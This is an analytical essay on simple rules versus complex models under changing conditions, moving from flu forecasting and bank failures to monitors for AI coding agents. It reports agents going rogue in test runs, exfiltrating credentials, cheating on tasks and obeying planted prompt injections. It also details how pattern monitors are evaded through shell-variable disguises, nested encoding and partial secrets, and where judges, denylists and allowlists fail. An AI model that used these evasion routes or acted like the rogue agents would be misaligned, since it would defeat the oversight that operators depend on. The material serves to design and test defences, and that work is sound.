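Google Flu Trends is a well-known failure under changing conditions. Google's engineers selected 45 search queries from 50 million candidates and combined them to estimate what share of US doctor visits were for flu. The model was trained on data for 2003 to 2007, and its estimates had a mean correlation of 0.97 with the official figures in its test year. In 2009 it missed the swine flu, which broke out in summer, when the training data had shown little flu. Google then raised the number of queries to about 160, and the new version overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. After two more updates, Google shut it down in 2015.

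Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Google Flu Trends with a rule that has no parameters to estimate. The rule predicts that this week's share of flu-related doctor visits will equal last week's, as reported by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule was off by 0.20 percentage points on average and Google Flu Trends by 0.38. A regression that used only last week's share and was refitted every week did about as well as the rule.

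Those results use the CDC's final, revised figures. With the CDC's first reports, which are all that a forecaster would have had at the time, the regression did slightly better than the rule, with an average error of 0.24 points compared with 0.27. Google's average error was 0.42.

Predictions based on the previous week's figure were more accurate than Google's, whether they came from a rule or a regression. An equally simple rule that used the figure from a year earlier was off by 0.73 points, nearly twice Google's error, which is hard to explain if the first rule did well because it was simple.

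Castle (2021), in *Commentary on “Transparent modelling of influenza incidence”*, argues that what helped was adaptability. Suppose that a series varies around a constant average and the average suddenly jumps. A model with the old average built in will be wrong by the size of the jump every week until someone updates it. The last-value rule is wrong by that much once, and then it has the new level. Its drawback is that it also copies last week's noise, which doubles the error variance. If weekly noise has variance *σ*² and the jump has size *J*, the expected squared errors after the first week are:

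- old average: *σ*² + *J*²
- last value: 2*σ*²

The last value therefore predicts better than the outdated average if the jump is larger than the standard deviation of the noise. Flu figures suit the rule because each one pools many doctor visits, which keeps the noise small. Single incidents are much noisier. In the severity example, using only the latest case would give an error of 1, compared with 0.251 for the outdated average.

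Complex models can adapt too, and Castle points out that a highly complex one won the M4 forecasting competition. The last-value rule can also fail badly. In an exponentially growing epidemic, last week's figure is always too low.

In *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2022), Katsikopoulos and colleagues agree that sudden shocks are a major challenge, but they dispute Castle's claim that strict variable selection prevents overfitting. Castle argues that a forecaster who tests 10,000 irrelevant variables at a significance level of 0.0001 will keep only one of them on average. Katsikopoulos and colleagues reply that Google had cut 50 million queries down to 45 variables and the model still failed. Both sides can be right, because overfitting and changing conditions are different problems. A search term may really have tracked illness in 2007 and then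 stopped doing so once news reports led healthy people to search for it.

A last-value rule for AI monitoring would need a regular source of fairly accurate counts, like the one the CDC publishes every Friday. An operator learns of wrongly blocked actions quickly, because users complain, but may learn of a missed danger months later or never.

### Which banks would fail

Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021) made another comparison using the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. Their study, *Taking uncertainty seriously*, began at the Bank of England and covered 116 large banks, 42 of which failed, in 25 countries. They scored each warning sign by subtracting its false-positive rate on the surviving banks from its recall on the failed ones and halving the result, so a perfect sign would score 0.50.

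The leverage ratio, a bank's capital divided by its total assets, scored 0.20. A more elaborate ratio that counts safer assets for less scored 0.11. Another elaborate measure, which weights every class of asset and funding by how stable it is, scored 0.07. The plain share of liquid assets also scored 0.07, so the simple measures did not always score higher than the elaborate ones.

The researchers also built a fast-and-frugal tree from four signs:

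1. Is the leverage ratio below 4.1%? If yes, raise a red flag. If no, go on.
2. Is the bank's stock-market value below 16.8% of its risk-weighted assets? If yes, raise a red flag. If no, go on.
3. Does the bank have less than about $177 billion of wholesale funding, mostly money from other institutions? If yes, clear it. If no, go on.
4. Are its loans less than 1.4 times its deposits? If yes, clear it. If no, raise a red flag.

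The tree flagged the Swiss bank UBS at the first question because its leverage ratio was 1.7%. UBS looked healthy on other measures, which might have offset the bad one in a regression. The tree cleared Wachovia, an American bank whose large holdings of subprime mortgages contributed to its failure, because none of the four questions was about subprime mortgages. Overall, the tree flagged 82% of the banks that failed and 50% of those that survived, a false-positive rate that would make a coding agent's monitor unusable.

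Logistic regression did about as well as the trees when the researchers fitted both to a random 70% of the banks and tested them on the rest, repeating this 1,000 times. Which did better depended on whether wholesale funding was among the signs. All of these banks went through the same crisis, so the test covers scarce data but not a new kind of crisis. Evidence from a longer period is less favourable to simple rules. Durand, Le Quang and Vialfont (2023) studied US banks from 2000 to 2018 in *Are Basel III requirements up to the task?* Logistic regression was among their best models, but so were random forests and gradient boosting, another method that combines decision trees.

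A simulation by Aikman and colleagues is closer to a test of changing conditions. Regulators require banks to hold capital against losses, and the amount can be set with fixed weights or with a model. The researchers used records from 1920 to 2011 to simulate long histories of loan defaults. The model set capital from default rates over the previous five years, at a level that losses were meant to exceed only once in 1,000 years. For a typical portfolio of company loans, losses exceeded that capital ten times as often as intended, but they never exceeded the capital set with fixed weights.

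The model failed because it used only the last five years of data. After a long calm, the bad years had dropped out of that window, so the model lowered the capital requirement before the next wave of defaults. The fixed weights required about one and a half times as much capital on average, which would help any scheme, but one version still did better than the model after the researchers scaled it to require the same average capital. The model did better on the riskiest loans, where losses exceeded capital in 6% of years, compared with 19% to 30% under the fixed weights.

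The model came close to its target when it had about 20 years of data, or when it could never use a default rate below half the historical one. That minimum eliminated the shortfalls on all but the riskiest loans. A team that keeps retuning a monitor on the last few months of traffic could make the model's mistake after a quiet period, and a fixed minimum strictness would likewise protect against it.

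Data goes out of date, so there is not always more of it to use. Aikman and colleagues cite a study in which investors with 25 assets did better by splitting their money equally than by optimising, unless they had more than 3,000 months of data. That is 250 years, and no market stays the same for that long. Change probably helps simple rules mainly by keeping samples small.

### Loans, drift and wrong labels

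In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, Hand (2006) argues that complex classifiers gain most of their accuracy from patterns that simple ones also capture. Their extra accuracy comes from finer details, which he says are the least likely to last when conditions change.

His main example is a British bank's records of customers who took out two-year personal loans between 1993 and 1997. He trained two classifiers on every second customer among the first 5,000: a linear rule, which adds up weighted facts about the customer, and a decision tree, the more complex of the two. He then tested both on other customers up to the 60,000th. The tree did better at first, but its lead began to fade at around the 40,000th customer. The bank could not have known for certain which of the first 5,000 loans were good until two years had passed. By then it was dealing with roughly the 40,000th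 customer, so the tree would have come into service just as its advantage was disappearing.

This result comes from a single data set, but it fits the calculation above, in which change makes a better estimate's advantage unimportant without reversing it. Stine, in *Comment*, had expected someone with Hand's experience to offer many more examples of complex models failing. Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, objected that new methods can be overhyped and still be important progress. In *Rejoinder*, Hand accepted Friedman's example of software that reads zip codes, and suggested that handwriting of this kind changes little over time.

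Hand also found that linear rules achieved at least 85% of the possible improvement over always guessing the most common class, on ten randomly chosen data sets. On one of these, the linear rule achieved 91% of the improvement but still made nearly six times as many errors as the best method (8.3% compared with 1.4%). That difference would matter a great deal for a monitor whose errors include letting dangerous actions through.

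Wrong labels cause a different problem. Suppose that reviewers mislabel a share *δ* of the cases in each class, and that an action's true probability of being dangerous is *p*. In the labels, its apparent probability is

*p** = (1 − *δ*)*p* + *δ*(1 − *p*).

When reviewers mislabel cases at random, the probabilities a classifier learns from their labels shift towards one half. This doesn't affect a monitor that blocks whatever is more likely dangerous than not, because no probability crosses one half. But misses usually do more harm than false alarms, so operators set lower thresholds. Suppose an operator blocks any action with at least a 5% chance of being dangerous, and reviewers mislabel 4% of cases. A classifier that learned these labels perfectly would block every action whose true chance of being dangerous was above about 1.1%.

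Any model fitted to those labels, simple or complex, has this problem. Hand adds that mislabelling makes the boundary between the classes harder to estimate, which hurts complex models more. A handwritten rule avoids both problems unless its author used the same labels to write it.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data

The strongest evidence against the unstable-world principle comes from image recognition. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and tested each on familiar data and on shifted data. In one task, the models learned to classify satellite images taken between 2002 and 2013. The shifted test used images from 2016 to 2018, and each model was scored only on the region where it did worst.

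Nearly all the models lost accuracy, but they kept their order. When accuracy under the new conditions was plotted against accuracy under familiar ones on a suitable scale, the models fell almost on a straight line, which explained 98% of the variation for the satellite images and more than 99% for several other shifts. On standard photo collections, older methods such as logistic regression and nearest neighbours fell on the same line as large neural networks, as did networks trained on as little as 1% of the data. The simple models lost as much accuracy as a complex model with the same familiar accuracy would have lost, so their simplicity did not protect them against the change. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) notes that several earlier benchmark studies had found the same relation.

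A trained model's accuracy on familiar data doesn't always predict its accuracy on new data, and in one medical task it barely predicted it at all. Models learned to spot tumours in tissue samples from some hospitals and were then tested on samples from a new hospital, which stained and photographed its slides differently. Models that were 95% accurate on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one.

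*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the usual relation can reverse, so that models with better accuracy on familiar data do worse after a shift. Noisy labels combined with many irrelevant features are enough to cause this. Roughly, a model can fit a wrong label only by using irrelevant details of the case, which may do little harm to accuracy until those details change. The logs of AI agents contain many such details, including file names, formatting and the habits of a particular model, and the reviewers who label them make mistakes. A monitor's builder therefore can't assume that the classifier with the best test score will still be the best when conditions change.

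These studies also compare fitted models only with other fitted models. None of them tested a handwritten rule about something stable, which might lose no accuracy. Pretrained models followed the same line as the other models in some tasks but a different one in others, such as identifying animals in photos from new camera locations. The image results are therefore weak evidence for or against language-model judges.

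### What changes around an AI monitor

AI monitors face several kinds of shift, and each affects different monitors.

A classifier is trained on outputs from the models available when its builders collected the data. Later models may phrase things differently or cause trouble in new ways. The *Truthgate* judge could work from final reports alone only because the agents admitted to cheating. If a later model didn't admit it, the judge would lose its best evidence. A check on whether the agent had altered a protected file would still work.

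Every new tool adds actions that no existing list includes. Denylists allow these actions by default and allowlists block them, while a classifier has no training examples of them. A judge may be able to work out what a new command does from the documentation. An engineer's ability to write a rule based on a guess is also most useful here, because the rule can cover a new tool on the day it arrives.

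**New tasks** change what harmless work looks like. An agent used to test a company's defences will spend much of its time searching for passwords, which would be alarming in an agent that writes marketing copy. A rule against searching for passwords would block the testing agent's legitimate work, and a classifier trained on office tasks might do the same. The base rate of dangerous outputs may also change, which would change the monitor's precision.

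**New languages.** The ShieldAgent test showed that translation alone can change a trained monitor's verdicts. A list of forbidden English words would probably do much worse, since it would match almost nothing in other languages. Translation wouldn't affect a limit on network destinations, because a server's address is the same in every language.

The usual test of a classifier, which uses a random sample held back from its training data, will not reveal any of these problems. Katsikopoulos and colleagues call this out-of-sample testing and distinguish it from out-of-population testing, where the test cases come from a later time or a different place. For a monitor, out-of-population testing would mean holding back every case from one model, tool or language during training, then checking how many of the dangerous ones the monitor catches.

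## Keyword and pattern lists

Most denylists are lists of words or text patterns. Two studies from 2026 tested such lists on dangerous actions unlike those the lists were based on, and in both, the lists did much worse than on familiar cases. These results do little to undermine the argument that simple rules hold up well on new data, because that argument is about rules like take-the-best, which have little in common with a list of hundreds of entries.

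### From text to verdict

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a pattern monitor for AI agents in detail. Suppose an agent proposes the command `r=rm; $r -rf /`. A search for `rm -rf` in that text finds nothing, but the shell, the program that carries out typed commands, will store `rm` under the name `r`, substitute it for `$r`, and run `rm -rf /`, an instruction to delete everything on the machine.

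1. Normalise the text. The monitor rewrites the command into plainer versions. It has nine kinds of rewriting, such as filling in stored names, decoding characters written as numbers, and joining up words that quotation marks have split. It never runs any part of the command, since that could do the very damage it is looking for. Here it produces `rm -rf /` and keeps the original as well.
2. Match. The monitor compares every version with 42 patterns for risky features and 170 rules. Most of these are regular expressions, a notation for describing whole families of strings at once.
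3. Weigh the hits. Every rule carries a severity and a verdict. The most severe match decides, whichever version of the command it came from.
4. Decide. The verdict is to allow the action, allow it with a warning, block it, or send it to a person. If nothing matches, the monitor allows the action, unless the operator has changed that default.

All this takes about 2 milliseconds. Step 3 resembles take-the-best, because a single match settles the matter.

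A monitor can also count how many listed terms a document contains, which is a form of tallying. Suppose harmless documents contain 0.1 listed terms on average, and that terms occur independently. About 9.5% of these documents will contain at least one term, but only 0.5% will contain two or more, so requiring a second hit cuts false alarms by a factor of about 20. Real terms cluster, however. An article that mentions one virus probably mentions others, so the second hit adds much less evidence than the calculation suggests.

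In a test on 630 commands, about 95 of them disguised, Yang's monitor missed 6.4% of the dangerous commands with normalising and 15.7% without it. Even with normalising, it missed some commands that had one disguise inside another, because it removed only the outer layer.

The length of the list matters too. A longer list catches more dangerous actions, but each added entry can cause false alarms. Yang also tried 50 handwritten patterns on a set of 300 actions. They raised no false alarms but missed 88.4% of the dangerous actions.

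### Dangerous strings and look-alike actions

A follow-up paper with the same short title, *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026), divides dangerous actions into two kinds. A **lexical threat** contains a stable string that harmless actions rarely contain. Examples are `rm -rf /` and the command for a reverse shell, which hands control of the machine to an outsider. A **semantic threat** looks like ordinary work. An agent might run the same command, `kubectl get secret`, which retrieves a stored password or key, either to find out why a program won't start or to steal the password.

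When the text is identical in both cases, no monitor that reads only the text, whether a pattern list or a judge, can get both right.

Which kind a threat belongs to depends partly on where the monitor works, just as take-the-best suits some environments and not others. The command that deleted PocketOS's database contained `volumeDelete`. That string identifies the danger almost perfectly in a company whose agents never have a reason to delete storage, but it would raise a false alarm at every routine deletion in a company whose agents create and delete test volumes all day.

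### 847 patterns against a judge

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran et al., 2026) compares four monitors on 216 runs of a coding agent. In half of the runs, the agent goes rogue at a known step, for instance by sending credentials to an outside address. In the other half, it does the same kind of task honestly. The runs were built from incident templates that were not used to develop the monitors.

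The pattern monitor had 847 regular expressions derived from widely used security rule sets. A second monitor enforced 23 kinds of constraint, such as a ban on writing files outside the sandbox. The judge was GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, which read each step together with the five before it. The hybrid ran the patterns first and sent the judge only the steps with an uncertain pattern score. Every monitor checked each step before the agent carried it out, and only the monitor's first alarm in a run counted.

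| Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate | Early-intervention rate | Precision at an 8.1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 0.23 | 0.089 |
| Constraints | 24.1% | 25.0% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Judge | 95.4% | 5.6% | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Hybrid | 75.9% | 44.4% | 0.40 | 0.13 |

(Felicia and colleagues give the precision of the patterns and the judge. The other two figures follow from the same arithmetic. The base rate is the share of rogue runs in a larger test set of theirs.)

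The patterns have respectable recall, but their precision is barely above the base rate of 0.081, which is what a monitor would achieve by flagging runs at random. The constraints' precision is slightly below the base rate.

The early-intervention rate is the share of detected rogue runs in which the first alarm comes at the first harmful step or within the next three. Earlier alarms earn no credit. The patterns scored 0.23, about the same as a monitor that sounds the alarm at a random step (0.24). On average, their first alarm came five steps too early, while the agent was still working honestly. Multiplying the rate by recall gives the share of all rogue runs that each monitor caught in time, which is 85% for the judge and 20% for the patterns. An early alarm still prevents the harm if the monitor blocks the run, but blocking every run the patterns flagged would also have stopped 78% of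 the honest runs.

The constraint monitor failed mainly because of gaps in its coverage. It caught none of the runs in which the agent raised its own permissions or hijacked computing power. More surprisingly, the hybrid had lower recall than either of its parts. Its patterns could mark a step as safe or dangerous, and the judge never saw the steps marked safe. On the larger test set, the patterns classified 74% of steps without the judge, which cut the judge's cost by 74% but also lost much of its accuracy.

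#### Thirteen chances to be wrong

A run has about 13 steps. If a monitor flags each harmless step with probability *p*, independently of the others, it flags an honest run with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)¹³.

For this to equal 77.8%, *p* has to be about 11%. The judge's 5.6% per run corresponds to about 0.4% per step.

An error rate of 11% per step is still high, but it is the combined rate of 847 patterns. If their mistakes are also independent, each pattern needs to match wrongly only once in about 7,300 harmless steps to produce the result in the table. An engineer who tested one such pattern alone would probably think it was excellent. False alarms added up in the same way in Beno's test, where 23 rules checked every action.

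Steps in the same run aren't independent. If a harmless file name matches a pattern once, it will probably match again a few steps later. Alarms therefore cluster in the same runs, so the true rate per step must be higher than 11% for the monitor to have flagged as many runs as it did.

#### How far to trust the comparison

Language models generated all of these runs to specification, and the researchers acknowledge that the runs are cleaner than real logs. The patterns also came from general-purpose rule sets, whereas a team writing a list for its own agent would soon delete the entries that the agent's routine work kept triggering. A test of one list can't establish Felicia and colleagues' conclusion that pattern monitors as a class are unsuited to real-time oversight.

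Their appendix reports the opposite result on a larger set of 1,278 runs, where the patterns flagged 18.6% of the honest runs and the judge flagged 36.4%. The researchers say these runs share templates with the material they used to develop the patterns, which made it unusually easy for the patterns to pass the honest ones. If so, the patterns were severely overfitted, since they flagged 77.8% of honest runs on new templates. The explanation is less convincing for the judge, whose recall was only 62% on the larger set, compared with 95% on the smaller one. Sharing templates with the patterns shouldn't make rogue runs harder for a judge to recognise. The judge probably does outperform the patterns on new incidents, but by how much is very uncertain.

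### What more rules can do

Yang's second paper tests whether writing more rules would improve results like these. It uses 630 actions from the first paper and 189 new ones. A second annotator labelled the new actions without seeing the original labels and largely agreed with them. Each monitor had to choose one of four verdicts (allow, warn, block or review), so it could choose the wrong verdict without missing a danger.

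| Monitor | Familiar: correct | Familiar: false positives | Familiar: missed | New: correct | New: false positives | New: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 rules | 95.4% | 2.1% | 6.1% | 48.1% | 22.4% | 52.9% |
| Rules plus an added pack | – | – | – | 56.1% | 22.4% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 as judge | 91.0% | 1.6% | 9.9% | 85.2% | 1.7% | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge | 89.7% | 1.1% | 7.8% | 84.1% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
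| GPT-5.5 as judge | 76.2% | 19.7% | 1.7% | 83.6% | 6.9% | 1.1% |

On familiar actions the rules beat every judge. On new ones they got fewer than half of the verdicts right, while the three strongest judges reached 83.6% to 85.2%. (Two weaker models scored 75.7% and 69.8%.)

The 95.4% overstates how well the rules work, because whenever one of the 630 actions exposed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and left the action in the test. Although the program that runs such a list estimates nothing from data, writing rules case by case is estimation by hand, and 170 rules written that way can overfit much as a regression with 170 weights can. Unlike take-the-best, a long list has many entries to learn, usually from a single example each. Overfitting isn't the only explanation for the result on the new set, though, because that set also deliberately included many attacks that resemble ordinary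 work.

To test the rules more fairly, Yang wrote an additional pack for cloud services and deployment systems, using development examples from the same threat families, and then tested it on the held-out actions. Overall accuracy rose only from 48% to 56%. Yang stresses how small that gain is, but the pack also cut the share of dangerous actions missed from 52.9% to 33.3% without increasing the false positive rate (last column of the table). That is a useful improvement from some handwritten patterns for an operator who mostly worries about misses, although the judges missed far fewer.

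Combining the rules with Sonnet 4.6 gave the best result on familiar actions. The rules were applied first, and Sonnet 4.6 could only make a verdict stricter, and only when its stated confidence passed a threshold. Accuracy rose to 98.3% and misses fell to 0.9%, with false positives still at 2.1%. The threshold matters, since an earlier arrangement that let a weaker judge tighten verdicts without one raised false positives from 2.3% to 9.0% on the set of 300 actions. On the new actions, adding a judge in this way reached only about 78% accuracy, which is worse than a strong judge alone, because the added judge cannot undo the rules' false alarms.

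### Is the limit structural?

Yang argues that patterns cannot separate semantic threats from their harmless twins, however many patterns anyone writes, because any pattern that catches the attack also catches the twin. The main evidence is that the extra rules left accuracy unchanged in three categories of action, at 29% for databases, 50% for software packages and 59% for a category of tricky but mostly routine system monitoring. The Opus 4.8 judge scored 86%, 80% and 78% on the same three.

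The argument is plainly right when two commands are identical, but the evidence for extending it to whole categories is thinner. Yang's table labels five categories as semantic, and the added rules improved accuracy on two of them, from 52% to 65% for sending data over the network and from 36% to 48% for build and deployment systems. Accuracy on the other three didn't improve, but this doesn't prove that better rules couldn't improve it, because the new set has only about 24 actions per category and a single author wrote the rules.

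The judge's success also cuts against the strongest version of the claim. A judge cannot use information that it doesn't have. If it gives the right verdict on 86% of the database actions, most of the harmful ones must differ from the harmless ones somewhere in what the judge reads, and the trouble lies in writing that difference down as a pattern. (It may also have had more to read. In the first version of the system, the judge received a description of each action along with the command.)

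A fairer test of fixed rules would let them use information other than the wording. In each of Yang's five pairs of twins, at least one further fact would usually distinguish the two.

| Harmless action | Harmful twin | A fact that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Send usage figures to the company's monitoring service | Send cloud credentials to a stranger's server | The destination |
| Upload a finished build to approved storage | Upload stolen secrets to the same storage | The file the data came from |
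| Read 100 rows from a database | Copy the whole user table to an outside program | Whether this account may start other programs |
| Retrieve a password to fix a fault | Retrieve the same password to steal it | Whether this task was given access to it |
| Install a popular package | Install a look-alike that runs an attacker's code | Whether the exact name is on a list of known packages |

Code can check nearly all of these facts without a model. Yang's system already records each action's destination, and a rule that compares destinations with a list would settle the first pair. The rule would fail on the second because, as Yang points out, an attack through an approved address passes a destination check.

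The second pair requires provenance, a record of where data came from. This is harder to build because the data has to be tracked from the file through every later step. Yang's first version has a rough substitute, a rule that looks for an agent reading a sensitive file, encoding the contents, and then sending something out. It is unknown whether this works, because both test sets in that paper present actions one at a time, so switching the sequence rules off changed nothing.

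The two password commands remain the hardest pair to tell apart, because they differ only in purpose, which no rule can detect. An operator can avoid having to judge purpose by deciding beforehand which tasks get which passwords. The rule can then check whether the agent has permission by looking it up. This won't cover every case, because users often state the limits of a permission in plain English, which a fixed rule cannot interpret.

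The limit Yang found therefore applies to text matching, not to fixed rules in general. Replacing exact patterns with similarity search doesn't remove it. When Yang gave each new action the verdict of the most similar recorded action, the verdict was right in about 58% of 98 semantic cases, roughly the same as always giving the most common answer. The recorded action most similar to an attack was often its harmless counterpart.

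Judges can still make pattern lists easier to maintain. In a simulation of 45,000 actions, Yang's system turned the judge's verdicts on lexical threats into new rules as it ran, and the share of actions that needed the judge fell from 50% to 44%.

### A list of 6,178 terms

Word lists work much better when false alarms do little harm. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a word list to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a language model's training data. The list screened documents before training rather than an AI's outputs, but it worked the same way as a monitor's list.

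The researchers had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, pick out technical terms from 15,231 papers on worrying topics and check that each term was relevant. They dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers, which left 6,178. These range from "phlebovirus", a genus of viruses, to "bioinformatics". The list is effectively a learned model, since labelled documents determined what went into it.

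The filter flagged any document containing two or more listed terms. One version removed every flagged document. In another, a trained classifier reviewed the flagged documents and could restore them. The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the filtered data. Training had a long main stage on web text and a short final stage with more scientific material. The hazard score below is the average score on two versions of a quiz on relevant biology, where guessing would get about 25%. The general score is the average across four tests of other abilities.

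| Filter | Removed from main stage | Removed from final stage | Hazard score | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| List only | 8.42% | 9.36% | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| List in main stage, list and classifier in final stage | 8.42% | 4.96% | 30.4% | 57.9% |

Using the classifier in both stages gave 30.5% and 57.4%. The crude filter was at least as good at removing the hazardous knowledge, and it lowered the model's general ability by only about half a point compared with no filter, even though it discarded so much data. The gaps between the filters are small enough that another training run might reorder them. A shorter account of the project, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, concludes that filtering too little is a more common worry than filtering too much.

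The list removed a lot of harmless text. On a test set of scientific papers and documents adapted from them, it caught 98% of the hazardous documents with a precision of 58%. When the researchers added web pages that the list had already flagged, precision fell to 44%. It would be lower still on the web as a whole, because more than a third of the documents in that test were hazardous. A stricter filter, which removed a flagged document only if the classifier also gave it a score of at least 0.5, removed 0.94% of the main training data, while the list alone removed 8.42%. If the stricter filter was about right, roughly eight out of nine documents that the list removed were harmless.

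That would be intolerable in a monitor for a coding agent, where each false alarm interrupts somebody's work. It matters less in training data, where a wrongly removed page is one of about 410 million and other pages teach most of the same things. A list also suits the subject matter. A virology paper can hardly avoid naming viruses, so much of this hazardous knowledge can be recognized by its vocabulary. Someone trying to get a harmful answer past a chatbot's word list has good reason to disguise that vocabulary, but the people who wrote old web pages had none, because the filter did not exist yet.

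### Whose text a word list removes

A second-stage classifier's threshold limits how many of a word list's mistakes it can correct. The documents that O'Brien and colleagues' filter removed included a Wikipedia page on a college basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, a news story about oil prices during the Omicron wave and, for no obvious reason, a programmer's question about protecting software from copying. The classifier had checked these documents too, but the researchers had set it to remove anything that scored above about 0.01, so it kept only the documents it was almost certain were harmless.

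Such mistakes can affect some groups of people more than others. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, measured whose names filters remove from training data. They took five samples of about 100,000 English web documents each and identified the people named in them who also appear in Wikidata, a public database. They sorted these people by sex and by whether their origins were Western or post-colonial, then applied seven filters that developers have used or could use. The table shows the share of mentions that each of four filters removed.

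| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Perspective classifier | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |

Google's researchers used the Shutterstock list of obscene words to clean C4, a well-known training set, by dropping any sentence that contained a listed word. In both groups, this filter removed nearly twice as large a share of the mentions of women as of men. The Hatebase list of hate speech terms removed far fewer mentions overall, and the share it removed was largest for post-colonial women.

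Trained classifiers can have the same problem. The profanity-check classifier removed fewer mentions than the Shutterstock list, but the disparity between groups was larger. It removed mentions of Western women at four times the rate of mentions of Western men. Google's Perspective classifier removed mentions of the groups at nearly equal rates.

Stranisci and Hardmeier counted the sentences each filter removed but did not check whether they were harmful, so these are not false-positive rates. Some of the gap may exist because web pages contain more obscene text about women. Either way, mentions of women are less frequent in the filtered data than in the original, and a single error rate for the whole data set would not show this.

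## Allowlists, permissions and spending caps

An allowlist contains what the agent needs for its work, and the monitor blocks everything else, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. Security engineers call this default-deny.

### Permissions for one task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an allowlist that changes as an AI agent works. A user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in a certain email. At first, the agent is allowed only to search for that email. The email contains a request to summarize the user's recent messages and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The allowlist then expands to include reading 20 recent emails, looking up the Slack account and posting there. Once the agent has found the account name, the allowlist narrows so that the agent can post only to that account.

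One of the 20 emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. This is a prompt injection, text that an attacker hides in material an agent will read in order to take control of the agent. If the agent obeys and calls the tool for sending email, Progent checks its "forbid" rules, then its "allow" rules, and applies the first one that matches. No rule matches this call, so Progent blocks it without having to recognise the email as an attack.

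The drawback is that the list must include every legitimate action. Suppose a task has 13 steps, and each step has a 98% chance of being on the list. If omissions are independent and any omission ends the task, the agent will finish only 0.98¹³, or 77%, of its tasks. An agent can sometimes find another way to do a blocked step, and Progent helps by returning an error message that explains the refusal.

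Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested a very strict setup, a sandbox with no network access. They observed no harm from any attack, but the agent succeeded in only 6 of 8 harmless runs in a pilot and 12 of 24 in a larger test. Every failure was on a task that required an upload.

Lists also need upkeep, because each task needs different permissions and writing a new list by hand for every request would take too long. Progent has a language model draft the list from the user's request and propose changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether the new list would permit any call that the old one did not. If so, the change needs approval; otherwise it takes effect at once. An injected instruction may fool the model, but it can't widen the list without approval. On AgentDojo, a standard benchmark in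 which agents do office, banking, travel and Slack tasks while reading data that may contain injections, 6% of changes needed approval.

Default-deny is much older than AI agents. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, advises organisations on keeping a list of authorised programs so that their computers block malware and unlicensed software. The institute's announcement, reprinted in CHIPS as *NIST Offers Guidance on Using Technology to Prevent Intrusions, Malware* (2015), presents such lists as one of several complementary measures. This is official advice and doesn't measure how many attacks the lists stop. It also only partly applies to agents. The program that deleted PocketOS's database was `curl`, which would be on almost any developer's list of authorised software. A list for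 agents has to cover what a program is asked to do as well as which program runs.

### Two conditions for a guarantee

Unlike trained classifiers, permission rules can guarantee that a forbidden action won't happen, however the agent reasons. The guarantee holds only if every action must pass the check before it takes effect, the rule can be stated in terms of facts available to the check, and those facts are true.

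*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a system built around these requirements. One of its rules blocks an action if it sends something outside the organisation, depends on untrusted text, and carries sensitive data. To apply this rule, FORGE keeps a record of provenance, which Yang's pattern rules lacked, showing which events may have influenced which others. If an agent reads a document from an outside vendor, then a confidential file, then tries to email a third party, the email depends on both and FORGE blocks it. The same email would pass if the agent had read only the vendor's document.

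Even a check that enforces its policy perfectly will allow any harmful action the policy permits. So *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes sound fixed defences as having zero misses relative to the enforced policy.

Singh and Srinivasa show how easily this happens. To make uploads possible again, they added a program outside the sandbox that sent the agent's requests to approved destinations. This restored uploads but also allowed a theft. An injected instruction had the agent add a secret to a report bound for the approved service, and the program sent it because the rule checked only the destination.

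They then added a check that refused any request containing a complete line from a file of secrets. All the harmless uploads still went through. But the check was a denylist, which blocks only what it lists, and two attacks in the larger test got past it by sending a secret without the rest of its line. In a separate test of 12 runs, they allowed only a precisely specified report. This stopped both attacks but also rejected two harmless reports with slightly different formatting. Standardising the format before the comparison fixed this in four further runs. These tests were very small and used a single model, so they show only that such failures can happen.

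### Which policies a gate can enforce

In 2000, Schneider showed that this kind of checking, in which a monitor watches an ordinary program run, can enforce only safety properties (Ray, 2026, *What Can Be Enforced?*). A safety property is a rule that is broken at a definite moment, if at all, and nothing that happens later can repair the violation. "Never delete the customer database" is a safety property, but "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is not, because the confirmation could always still arrive.

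A monitor that can hold actions back could enforce the confirmation rule by delaying each payment until its confirmation came. A gate that must allow or block each action immediately can't enforce the rule, because it may allow a payment that is never confirmed or block one that the agent was about to confirm.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical example of such a rule, in which a security team requires every incident ticket to be resolved or escalated before an agent finishes. The system checks the agent's whole plan before any of it runs, and rejects the plan if any path leaves a ticket open. The agent must therefore write its plan in advance. The check also simplifies loops, so it can reject some safe plans.

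Ray asks which policies a gate can enforce on an AI agent, whose actions often can't be undone and whose rules may depend on a fallible judge. His example is an assistant that can send email and transfer money under three policies:

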